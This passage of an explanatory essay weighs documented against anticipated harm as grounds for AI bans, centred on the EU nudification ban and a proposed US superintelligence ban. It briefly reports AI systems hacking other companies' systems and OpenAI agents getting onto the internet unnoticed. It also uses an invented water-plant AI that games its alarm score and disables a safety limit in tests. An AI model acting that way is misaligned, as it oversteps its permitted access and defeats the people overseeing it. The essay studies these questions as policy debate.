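# Documented harm and anticipated harm as grounds for banning AI

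## What is an AI prohibition, and what kinds of harm are used to justify one?

An AI prohibition is a law that forbids people to build, sell or use a certain kind of AI system and punishes violators. Some legislators justify these laws by pointing to people the technology has already hurt, while others argue that a possible harm is so large that it would be a mistake to wait for it to happen. The two newest prohibitions have different justifications.

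On 2 December 2026 the European Union began applying a ban on "nudification" systems, which turn an ordinary picture of someone into a fake nude or sexual image without their consent. The ban followed documented harm to victims. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislature's statement of reasons, cites the "widespread use" of these systems and describes the images as sexual violence, particularly against women.

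In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Nobody has shown that such a system exists, so there are no documented victims.

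### Use bans and capability prohibitions

A *use ban* forbids a particular application of AI. A *capability prohibition* forbids building or possessing AI systems that can do certain things, whatever anyone uses them for.

The European rule is a use ban. According to its recitals, it should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. A company breaks the rule by marketing a system whose purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it by using any system for that purpose. The American bill covers building as well as deploying. Under the American bill, a laboratory that built a superintelligence would break the law even if it never used the system.

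This affects enforcement, because an authority enforcing a use ban has to find out what somebody sold or did, while one enforcing a capability prohibition has to find out what a system could do. It can run a *capability evaluation*, which tests whether a system can do something dangerous before it has harmed anyone, or it can rely on a substitute that is easier to measure. The American bill uses a substitute for its temporary pause on "advanced" AI, which covers systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An inspector can count these operations, but the count is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

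Small changes of wording also matter more when the law targets an ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, proposed to forbid systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced covers only systems that exceed it. On the day they announced the plan, OpenAI released a model named Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that equals human reasoning. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that Astra was a forbidden system.

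A ban on using an AI tool still allows the tool to exist. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other civil-society groups object that European companies may still develop and export systems they cannot lawfully sell at home.

Campaigners for AI "red lines" draw a similar distinction. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, seeks prohibitions on what an AI system may be "built or used to do", in the words of the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Its proponents separate unacceptable uses, such as mass surveillance, from unacceptable behaviours, which Fast Company (2025) describes as including both capabilities and actions. A system that can copy itself to another computer but never does so would comply with a ban on the action and violate a ban on the capability.

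Governments can also use milder instruments than bans, such as licensing, which permits an activity only to those who first satisfy an authority. Sanders and Casar's bill includes both. After the pause, companies would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced systems. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause is a ban that would end once the department had its staff and rules.

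Liability permits the activity and makes whoever causes an injury pay for it afterwards. A disclosure duty permits the activity as long as people know about it. Since 2 August 2026, for instance, the EU has required that users be told that chatbots are not human and that deepfakes be labelled (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Under a ban, no permit, payment or label makes the conduct lawful. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, justified going further on nudified images by saying that removing them after the harm, or being transparent about them, "is not nearly enough" (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

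### A scale from theory to injury

*Documented harm* is injury or loss to people that someone has recorded and traced to an AI system. *Anticipated harm* is injury or loss that has not happened but that someone predicts from theory, tests, trends or analogy. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, makes much the same distinction. It defines an AI "incident" as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment, and an AI "hazard" as one that involves only potential harm.

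"Anticipated harm" is too broad a category. It includes both an accident that a technician prevented at the last second and a harm that exists only in a thought experiment. People who design reporting systems already make finer distinctions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the "level of risk materialization" as one of seven dimensions of such a system and covers near misses separately. A five-step scale is enough for arguments about bans.

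The weakest direct evidence of danger is a *theoretical argument*, which is based on how a system works or what it aims at, without any observation of the dangerous event. Suppose a town uses an AI system to control the chlorination of its drinking water. An engineer notices that the system earns a higher score when the plant raises fewer alarms, and points out that the easiest way to have fewer alarms is to switch them off.

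One step up is *extrapolation from a trend*, in which someone measures a trend and projects it beyond the data. The first version of the system could carry out four plant operations in a row without help, the second eight, and the third sixteen. Disabling the limit on the chlorine dose takes about thirty, so the next version will be able to do it if the doubling continues.

The next case is a *dangerous ability shown in a test*. Testers give a new version of the system a simulated copy of the plant, and it disables the limit in six runs out of fifty. This shows that the system can disable the limit, though the town's water is unaffected and nobody knows whether the system would do the same in the real plant.

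A *near miss* is a real event that would have caused injury if nothing had intervened. For example, one night the system at the plant raises the dose to a poisonous level, and a technician happens to see the gauge and closes the valve by hand. *Recorded injury* is at the top of the scale, as when forty people go to hospital and investigators trace the poisoning to the system's commands.

The steps rank how directly the evidence bears on the harm, not how bad the harm would be. More direct evidence does not always justify more confidence. An engineer relying only on theory can be surer that a cardboard bridge will collapse than a doctor can be that forty stomach aches came from one particular well. Near misses are especially hard to interpret because the same event is evidence both that the danger is real and that the safeguards work.

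A single event can also be a documented case of one harm and only limited evidence for another. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. These incidents are documented cases of computer intrusion, but for the disempowerment of humanity, which the bill is meant to prevent, they show at most that some of the necessary abilities exist. When people disagree about whether catastrophic AI risk is "already here", they are often talking about different harms.

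### What "no recorded harm" can mean

Opponents of a ban often point out that nobody has recorded any harm from the system. This may be because the system is safe, because nobody looked for harm, or because the harm has not had time to occur. The hospital in the invented town may record no poisonings because the water is chlorinated correctly, because the doctors never ask patients what they drank, or because the system started running only last week.

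How much the absence of victims reveals about the risk depends on which explanation is right. If a harm occurs at random, and plants run the system for a total of *n* years without a case, the true rate is below about 3/*n* per plant per year, with 95% confidence. For a thousand years of operation, that upper limit is 0.3%. This assumes that every case would have been noticed. If people notice only one case in ten, the limit rises tenfold, to 3%. Years of operation count towards *n* only if the harm would have become apparent by now, so *n* can still be small after a decade of use if a contaminant acts slowly. For a system that has never run, *n* is zero, and the absence of victims sets no upper limit on the rate.

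AI companies sometimes fail to look for problems. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. People outside a company have less information about its systems than the company does, and European Digital Rights and its co-signatories argue that the law that introduced the nudification ban made this worse. The law reduced what companies must enter in a public EU database when they decide that their own system is not "high-risk". They no longer have to list the countries where they market the system or their reasons for the exemption.

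The groups also complain of a "selective recognition of harms", arguing that lawmakers acted on intimate images but left police and migration authorities free to use emotion-recognition tools. If they are right, the record of victims depends partly on whose complaints get attention.

The third explanation, that the harm has not had time to occur, matters most to supporters of a superintelligence ban, since superintelligence does not yet exist and so cannot have harmed anyone. It is also the easiest to abuse, because anyone can claim that a technology they fear will harm people later, and the lack of recorded harm can never disprove the claim. The explanation therefore needs support from elsewhere on the scale.

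### The two camps

*Rights and reliability critics* are civil-rights groups and researchers who object mainly to the harms and failures of today's AI, such as wrongful surveillance, discriminatory decisions and tools that do not work as sold. *Catastrophic-risk advocates* are researchers, campaigners and legislators who want rules aimed at mass-casualty misuse or at loss of human control of AI. Use bans roughly match the critics' concerns and capability prohibitions roughly match the advocates' concerns, but members of each camp disagree about remedies.

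The nudification ban divided rights groups. In April 2026, the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch strongly supported adding the ban in its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, arguing that existing law dealt mainly with how such images spread. Two months later it signed the joint paper with European Digital Rights. That paper calls the harms "real and severe" but criticises the ban as rushed and possibly too broad, with risks for sex workers, sexual-health information and security testing, and urges the European Parliament to reject the whole package of amendments. The two positions are compatible, since a group can want a ban and object to the one proposed, but they show that groups can agree about the harm to victims and still disagree about the law.

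People who warn of catastrophic risk from AI include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes a call they backed to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Some of them work in the industry. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who considers an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path and supports the American bill.

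Others who share the worry do not support it. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not impose a pause on its own companies without an international agreement.

Many people treat both the harm done to people now and the harm that may come later as reasons to limit AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists engineered pandemics and systematic human rights violations in the same sentence. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human-rights organisation, wants governments to adopt red lines as part of their human rights obligations, and wants an international scientific panel to gather evidence on high-risk capabilities.

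Two terms from law and philosophy recur in the dispute. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before science has established a suspected harm. The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce evidence, which may fall on those who want a ban or on those who want to build or use the system. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of scientists' meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), places the burden on developers. They would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. A rule that bans must wait for recorded victims places the burden on those who want the ban.

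## Why do rights and reliability critics want bans tied to recorded victims?

Most critics who place the burden of proof on the people asking for a ban want lawmakers to deal with the injuries AI has already caused before forbidding systems that nobody has built. They rarely state the rule as bluntly as "no victims, no ban". They have four independent reasons: outsiders can check a record of harm, injured people have a special claim on the law, talk of extinction draws attention away from the injured, and restricting people because of a prediction takes away too much liberty.

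### Outsiders can check a record of harm

Investigators, courts and lawmakers can work from the facts of a harm that has already happened, which they cannot do with a catastrophe that has not. When a fake nude of a real woman appears online, an investigator can find out which program produced it, who sold the program and who typed in the request. The seller can dispute each finding, and a court can decide who is right. After enough cases, lawmakers also know what conduct to forbid.

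Blake Richards and colleagues point out in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that researchers have published rigorous studies of present harms and have proposed remedies. Richards and colleagues accept near-term forecasts, but they think planning around distant ones is impractical because the unknowns "grow exponentially" further ahead.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the argument more precise. They call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation made today could show that it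 will never happen. Kapoor and Narayanan consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid. In that scenario, an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty first, by funding research and monitoring how people use AI. They give little weight to numerical estimates of the danger, which they regard as personal judgements.

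In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster progress, rejects the distinction. It argues that someone with perfect foresight would put both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0% or 100%, so our estimates of both reflect human ignorance. Its more practical objection is that waiting has a downside. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus: one extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic, while the other thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The first school was right, and those who waited for proof lost time. One success does not vindicate every alarm, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It argues that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of safety.

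The asteroid example supports both sides to some extent. Astronomers took YR4 seriously before it had hit anything, but nobody evacuated a city over a 2% chance of impact. They could keep measuring because the possible impact was seven years away. Uncertainty about a risk is a good reason to investigate it, but it is a good reason to postpone a ban only if the investigation is likely to finish in time.

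Evidence can also be checked without a victim. In its summary of a November 2026 article, the AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the AI industry, reports that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims." It says she also points to the rigorous methods of existing risk assessment. Engineers apply such methods to reactors and aircraft before any accident happens. A critic who reasons like Khlaaf wants claims that others can test, and a record of victims is only one kind of evidence that allows this.

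### What the law owes people who are already injured

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch distrust calculations that make future catastrophe look more important than present injustice. Their *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* criticises longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. A longtermist may multiply a small change in the probability of extinction by the number of people who might one day live. The linguist Emily Bender ridicules one such number, 10^58 future people, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). A policy that lowered the risk of losing them by only one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 expected lives, more than a hundred million times the world's present population, so preventing a wrongful arrest or a fake nude would count for almost nothing in comparison.

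Müller and Spielkamp reply that a gain elsewhere does not cancel a violation of someone's basic rights. They accept that future people matter, and object only to a method of counting in which those people's interests always prevail.

Philosophers and economists have long debated a similar problem. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public will send money to save one sick girl but will barely react to news that poorer hospital facilities will cause a few more deaths. The girl is an *identified* victim, and the patients who will die in the worse hospitals are *statistical* victims, because nobody can say in advance who they are. Some people see the preference for identified victims as a bias, while others think it can be justified.

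One justification comes from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. T. M. Scanlon, who developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends a version that discounts each complaint by the probability of the harm. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the same money on ventilation that reduces the risk of death for each of a thousand other miners from 0.4% to 0.1%. The ventilation would save three lives on average. But the trapped miner will certainly die without the rescue, while each of the others faces only an extra 0.3% risk of death without the ventilation, so on this reasoning the company should rescue the trapped miner.

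The usual objection is that about three of the thousand will die without the ventilation. Each of them will also lose a whole life, and it makes no difference to them that nobody knew their names beforehand.

Even if the justification succeeds, it is hard to apply to bans, because a ban does not rescue anyone who has already been hurt. A woman whose fake nude circulated last year gains little from a law that stops people making new ones. The law protects future targets, who are statistical victims. She can instead claim compensation, removal of the images and perhaps an assurance that it will not happen again. The principles on remedies for gross violations of human rights that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005 include "guarantees of non-repetition". Such guarantees may give injured people a claim to a ban on whatever injured them, but no reason to oppose a ban on something else unless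 legislators cannot do both.

The phrase "hypothetical people" also conflates people who do not exist yet with people alive today who may be harmed later. If warnings about the timing of superintelligence are correct, most of the people it would kill have already been born, including today's victims of AI. Anyone who thinks there is a 1% chance of such a catastrophe must grant everybody alive a complaint worth 1% of a life, more than three times the complaint of each miner who lacks ventilation. This calculation excludes future generations, so Müller and Spielkamp's objection to astronomical numbers defeats one popular argument for a ban but does not refute the whole case for one.

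### Does talk of extinction divert attention from victims?

If legislators lack the time or money to address both documented and anticipated harm, people AI is already hurting have a reason to object to putting anticipated harm first. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for measuring racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, argued in *Unmasking AI* (2023) that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention from those people.

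The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of language models. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of its four authors, objected that it was unclear which systems the pause covered and that the letter promoted priorities that suited FLI's supporters. Mitchell said that ignoring present harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her co-authors Bender and Timnit Gebru also criticised the letter.

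Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, thinks that diverting attention to existential risk benefits the AI industry. His article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) begins with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a better strategy, which is to talk about a danger so large that discrimination and deepfakes look minor beside it, and so technical that only they seem able to manage it. He notes that none of the executives who backed the 2023 call for a pause paused. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. She later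 pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked than planned it together.

The blogger Scott Alexander calls such theories "clearly false". He argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that researchers without company ties are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid. The second point is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but it does not answer Buolamwini, because sincere warnings can take up legislators' time as easily as cynical ones.

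Whether the warnings serve the industry's interests depends on the law they produce. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, and that safety experts say it would still allow dangerous progress. A suspicious reader could see this as a leading company asking for rules it can accept. Sanders and Casar's bill is much harder to see that way because it threatens companies with what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty" and individuals with up to 20 years in prison.

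Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the diversion claim into parts. Its supporters say that talk of extinction attracts investment, puts technology executives at the centre of policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. Swoboda and colleagues examine whether each of these is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it takes anything away from present victims. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, for example, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the worry about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the diversion claim were true. Swoboda and colleagues concede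 that some diversion is possible. Risto Uuk works at FLI.

### What the survey experiments found

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on members of the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. No one took part in more than one experiment.

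Each experiment had four groups of participants. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

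The headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If worry were limited, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes in those ratings, compared with the control group, were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
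|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| They are likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would be serious | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the diversion claim, narrowly missed significance (corrected *p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The uncorrected *p*-value there, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

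This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary readers care less about deepfakes or bias, but it is much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, whereas a committee with ten days for hearings has to choose between them. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, donors and their own advisers for years, while the experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

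The evidence about institutions is mixed. Müller and Spielkamp describe how a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety research, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. This is a plausible channel of influence, since Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of "Insight Forums". Bender complains about the attention the forums gave to extinction, but the figure she cites is one forum out of nine. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) gives a stronger example from Britain, where the government set up a taskforce to concentrate on extreme risks. Catastrophic-risk advocates have clearly won money and institutions of their own, but none of these critics identifies a law protecting present victims that failed because of those advocates. The EU's nudification ban passed after more than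 three years of prominent warnings about extinction.

### Liberty and "extraordinary" interventions

Kapoor and Narayanan have a different objection, which does not depend on anyone being diverted. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation, such as stopping companies from selling products the government thinks are too dangerous. Because Thompson did not define "extraordinary", they propose three signs of an extraordinary intervention.

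- It is precautionary. It restricts people because of anticipated harm, before anybody has shown that the harm will occur.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible. A limit on what AI companies may release falls on toolmakers and their law-abiding customers, although criminals do the damage.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order that avoids democratic checks.

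An intervention may have only some of the three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want better reasons for it than for a response to demonstrated harm, especially if a less restrictive measure would work.

Their reasons come partly from political philosophy. In the 2025 essay, they appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people do not believe that AI will escape human control, so a licence requirement based on that belief seems illegitimate to the critics. They do not have the same objection to public funding for better defences, because it restricts nobody's freedom.

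Another reason is the fear that restrictions on AI would escalate. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that checks on new models could lead to controls on publishing research and on the movement of researchers, and they ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. The United States has tried similar controls before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. In the same period, the American government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping.

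Sanders and Casar's bill fits the three marks only partly. It is precautionary, but it would go through Congress by the ordinary process. Whether it burdens people who are not responsible depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. The developer is at most indirectly to blame if terrorists misuse a model, but is the obvious party to restrain if the model itself escapes control. The EU's nudification ban, by contrast, responds to recorded harm, yet it too restricts sellers for what their customers do.

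People exposed to a danger also have a claim to liberty. A company that builds something with a real chance of killing them has not asked for their consent, and they could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. The liberal principle therefore favours the developer only if building the system counts as the default and stopping it as interference.

### Resilience as the alternative to nonproliferation

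Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in *resilience*, which means strengthening society's defences and its ability to recover. Their model is computer security. When the first worms spread across the internet and teenagers took down major websites, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, fixed software faster and improved browsers. Programs that find security flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited more because they have better access to their own systems.

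They recommend similar measures for AI. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get AI tools to test their own defences. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully, and authorities would track dangerous materials. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used AI. The 2025 essay adds early-warning systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers.

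They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, by which they mean trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation has a physical chokepoint, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get, yet it has still required decades of inspections, diplomacy and sometimes military force. They estimate that rivals can match the leading AI models within months, and the methods for building AI are widely known. If somebody steals a model or discovers a cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on keeping powerful AI scarce will have few other defences.

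As an invented example, suppose twenty organisations could build a dangerous system, and controls have a 98% chance of stopping each one in any given year. The chance that they stop all twenty for five years is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Now suppose instead that anyone can use the system, but an attacker must get past four independent defences, each of which stops half of all attempts. One attempt in sixteen succeeds, and if one defence fails completely, the other three still stop seven attempts in eight.

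But resilience doesn't work when a single successful attempt would be fatal. At the same rate, about six in a hundred attempts would succeed. A society can recover from six computer intrusions and improve its defences after each one. If any one success would be fatal, however, the chance of surviving all hundred attempts is (15/16)^100, less than 0.2%. Kapoor and Narayanan borrow their definition of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to absorb shocks while keeping essentially the same function and identity. No system would be left to recover after extinction, and nobody would be in a position to repair it if humans permanently lost control. Swoboda and colleagues likewise argue that if superintelligence does threaten humanity's existence, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

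The AI Futures Project adds that defences designed to stop ordinary criminals may not work against a much more capable opponent. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who advised people to choose a good password but said nothing would protect them from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service.

Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that brittle controls only postpone an irreparable loss. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release can give defenders time. They also admit that some of their measures, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. They call the American government's efforts to build resilience "underwhelming", because resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, while a restriction on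 companies needs only one executive order.

The disagreement depends on whether any AI disaster would be irreversible. People can recover from phishing, fraud and most computer intrusions, and resilience has worked well against them, but it is untested against a superintelligence beyond human control.

### The same standard in the hands of industry's allies

People who want hardly any AI bans also demand evidence of harm. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-friendly Washington think tank, called it a "profound mistake". He argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of its worst risks "remain speculative", and that a ban would give China a strategic advantage.

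This resembles what the rights groups say about extinction, but here the standard is applied only to harms. The bill would leave today's tangible benefits in place but prevent those of more capable systems, which Castro says "could" speed up medical breakthroughs and raise productivity. Those benefits are predictions, and so is the claim that China would gain a decisive lead. Anyone who accepts these predictions as reasons against a ban cannot dismiss the predicted harms merely because they are predictions.

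The two groups differ most clearly in how they respond once there are victims. The rights groups treat a record of harm as a reason to act, while ITIF contested the record on facial recognition. AlgorithmWatch asked for a ban on nudification systems, and European Digital Rights and its allies want the law to extend further, to emotion recognition by police and migration authorities. After Buolamwini and others had measured facial recognition's errors on darker-skinned faces and campaigners had called for bans, ITIF published *Critics Were Wrong* (2020), which argued that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist.

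Kapoor and Narayanan, who belong to neither group, oppose restrictions on capabilities, as ITIF does. But they want more transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside researchers, and they consider inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy more important than runaway AI.

### Where rights groups stand on a superintelligence ban

The most hostile comments come from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. On a podcast with Bender in May 2026, four months before the bill was announced, DAIR's director of research, Alex Hanna, was frustrated that Sanders had hosted a panel on existential risk and mentioned data centres and labour only in passing before returning to extinction. The podcast's guest, Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, objected that people who give such warnings blame an imaginary machine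 and so excuse those who build and profit from real ones. AI Now's criticism is milder. In October its senior director, Kate Brennan, urged a discussion of AI rules to move from "abstract risk" to harms that companies are causing now.

Other progressive groups have moved towards the catastrophic-risk advocates. In September, JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation, complained that lawmakers had failed to act despite warnings from several AI insiders, according to Common Dreams, though the complaint is not an endorsement of the ban. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that labour unions and progressive advocacy groups joined faith groups and conservative media figures in a declaration of shared principles. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) objects to a "race to replace" people and lists privacy,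 civil liberties and national security among the things at risk.

People can also support a slowdown without believing in superintelligence, on the grounds that the race to build it is already harming people. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames a number of present harms on the reckless experiments of companies that believe in superintelligence. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, campaigns against the data centres these companies build. Schlosberg and Jones (2026) make the group's case for a halt in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, citing threats to the economy, democracy and the planet.

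## What does a record of victims prove, and what does it leave out?

The EU's ban on nudification is the clearest case of an AI ban based on documented harm to victims. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who steered it through, spoke of "real people whose lives can be turned upside down by a few clicks", according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The record behind the ban is large and mostly public, so it is a fair test of whether documented harm can justify a ban on its own, and it justifies this one only in part.

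### From the first apps to the ban

In June 2019 a programmer who called himself Alberto released DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. He withdrew it within days, after the news site Motherboard reported on it, but copies kept circulating. By the end of July 2020, users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women, according to the security company Sensity. In September 2023 more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that local boys had made fake nudes of them. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 nudification services that month.

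The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, banned eight practices but not nudification. It required only a label for deepfakes.

The scandal that changed lawmakers' minds began on the social network X in December 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns X, let users edit images with its chatbot, Grok. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

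On 8 January X limited the feature to paying users, and a week later it said Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual images in private. Later that month EU officials opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risks "seem to have materialised".

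The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include a nudification ban. McNamara says he made sure the package dealt with the issue. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Members voted on the whole package, which also postponed other parts of the Act, so the figures do not measure support for the ban itself. The law entered into force in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

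### Who made the images, and of whom

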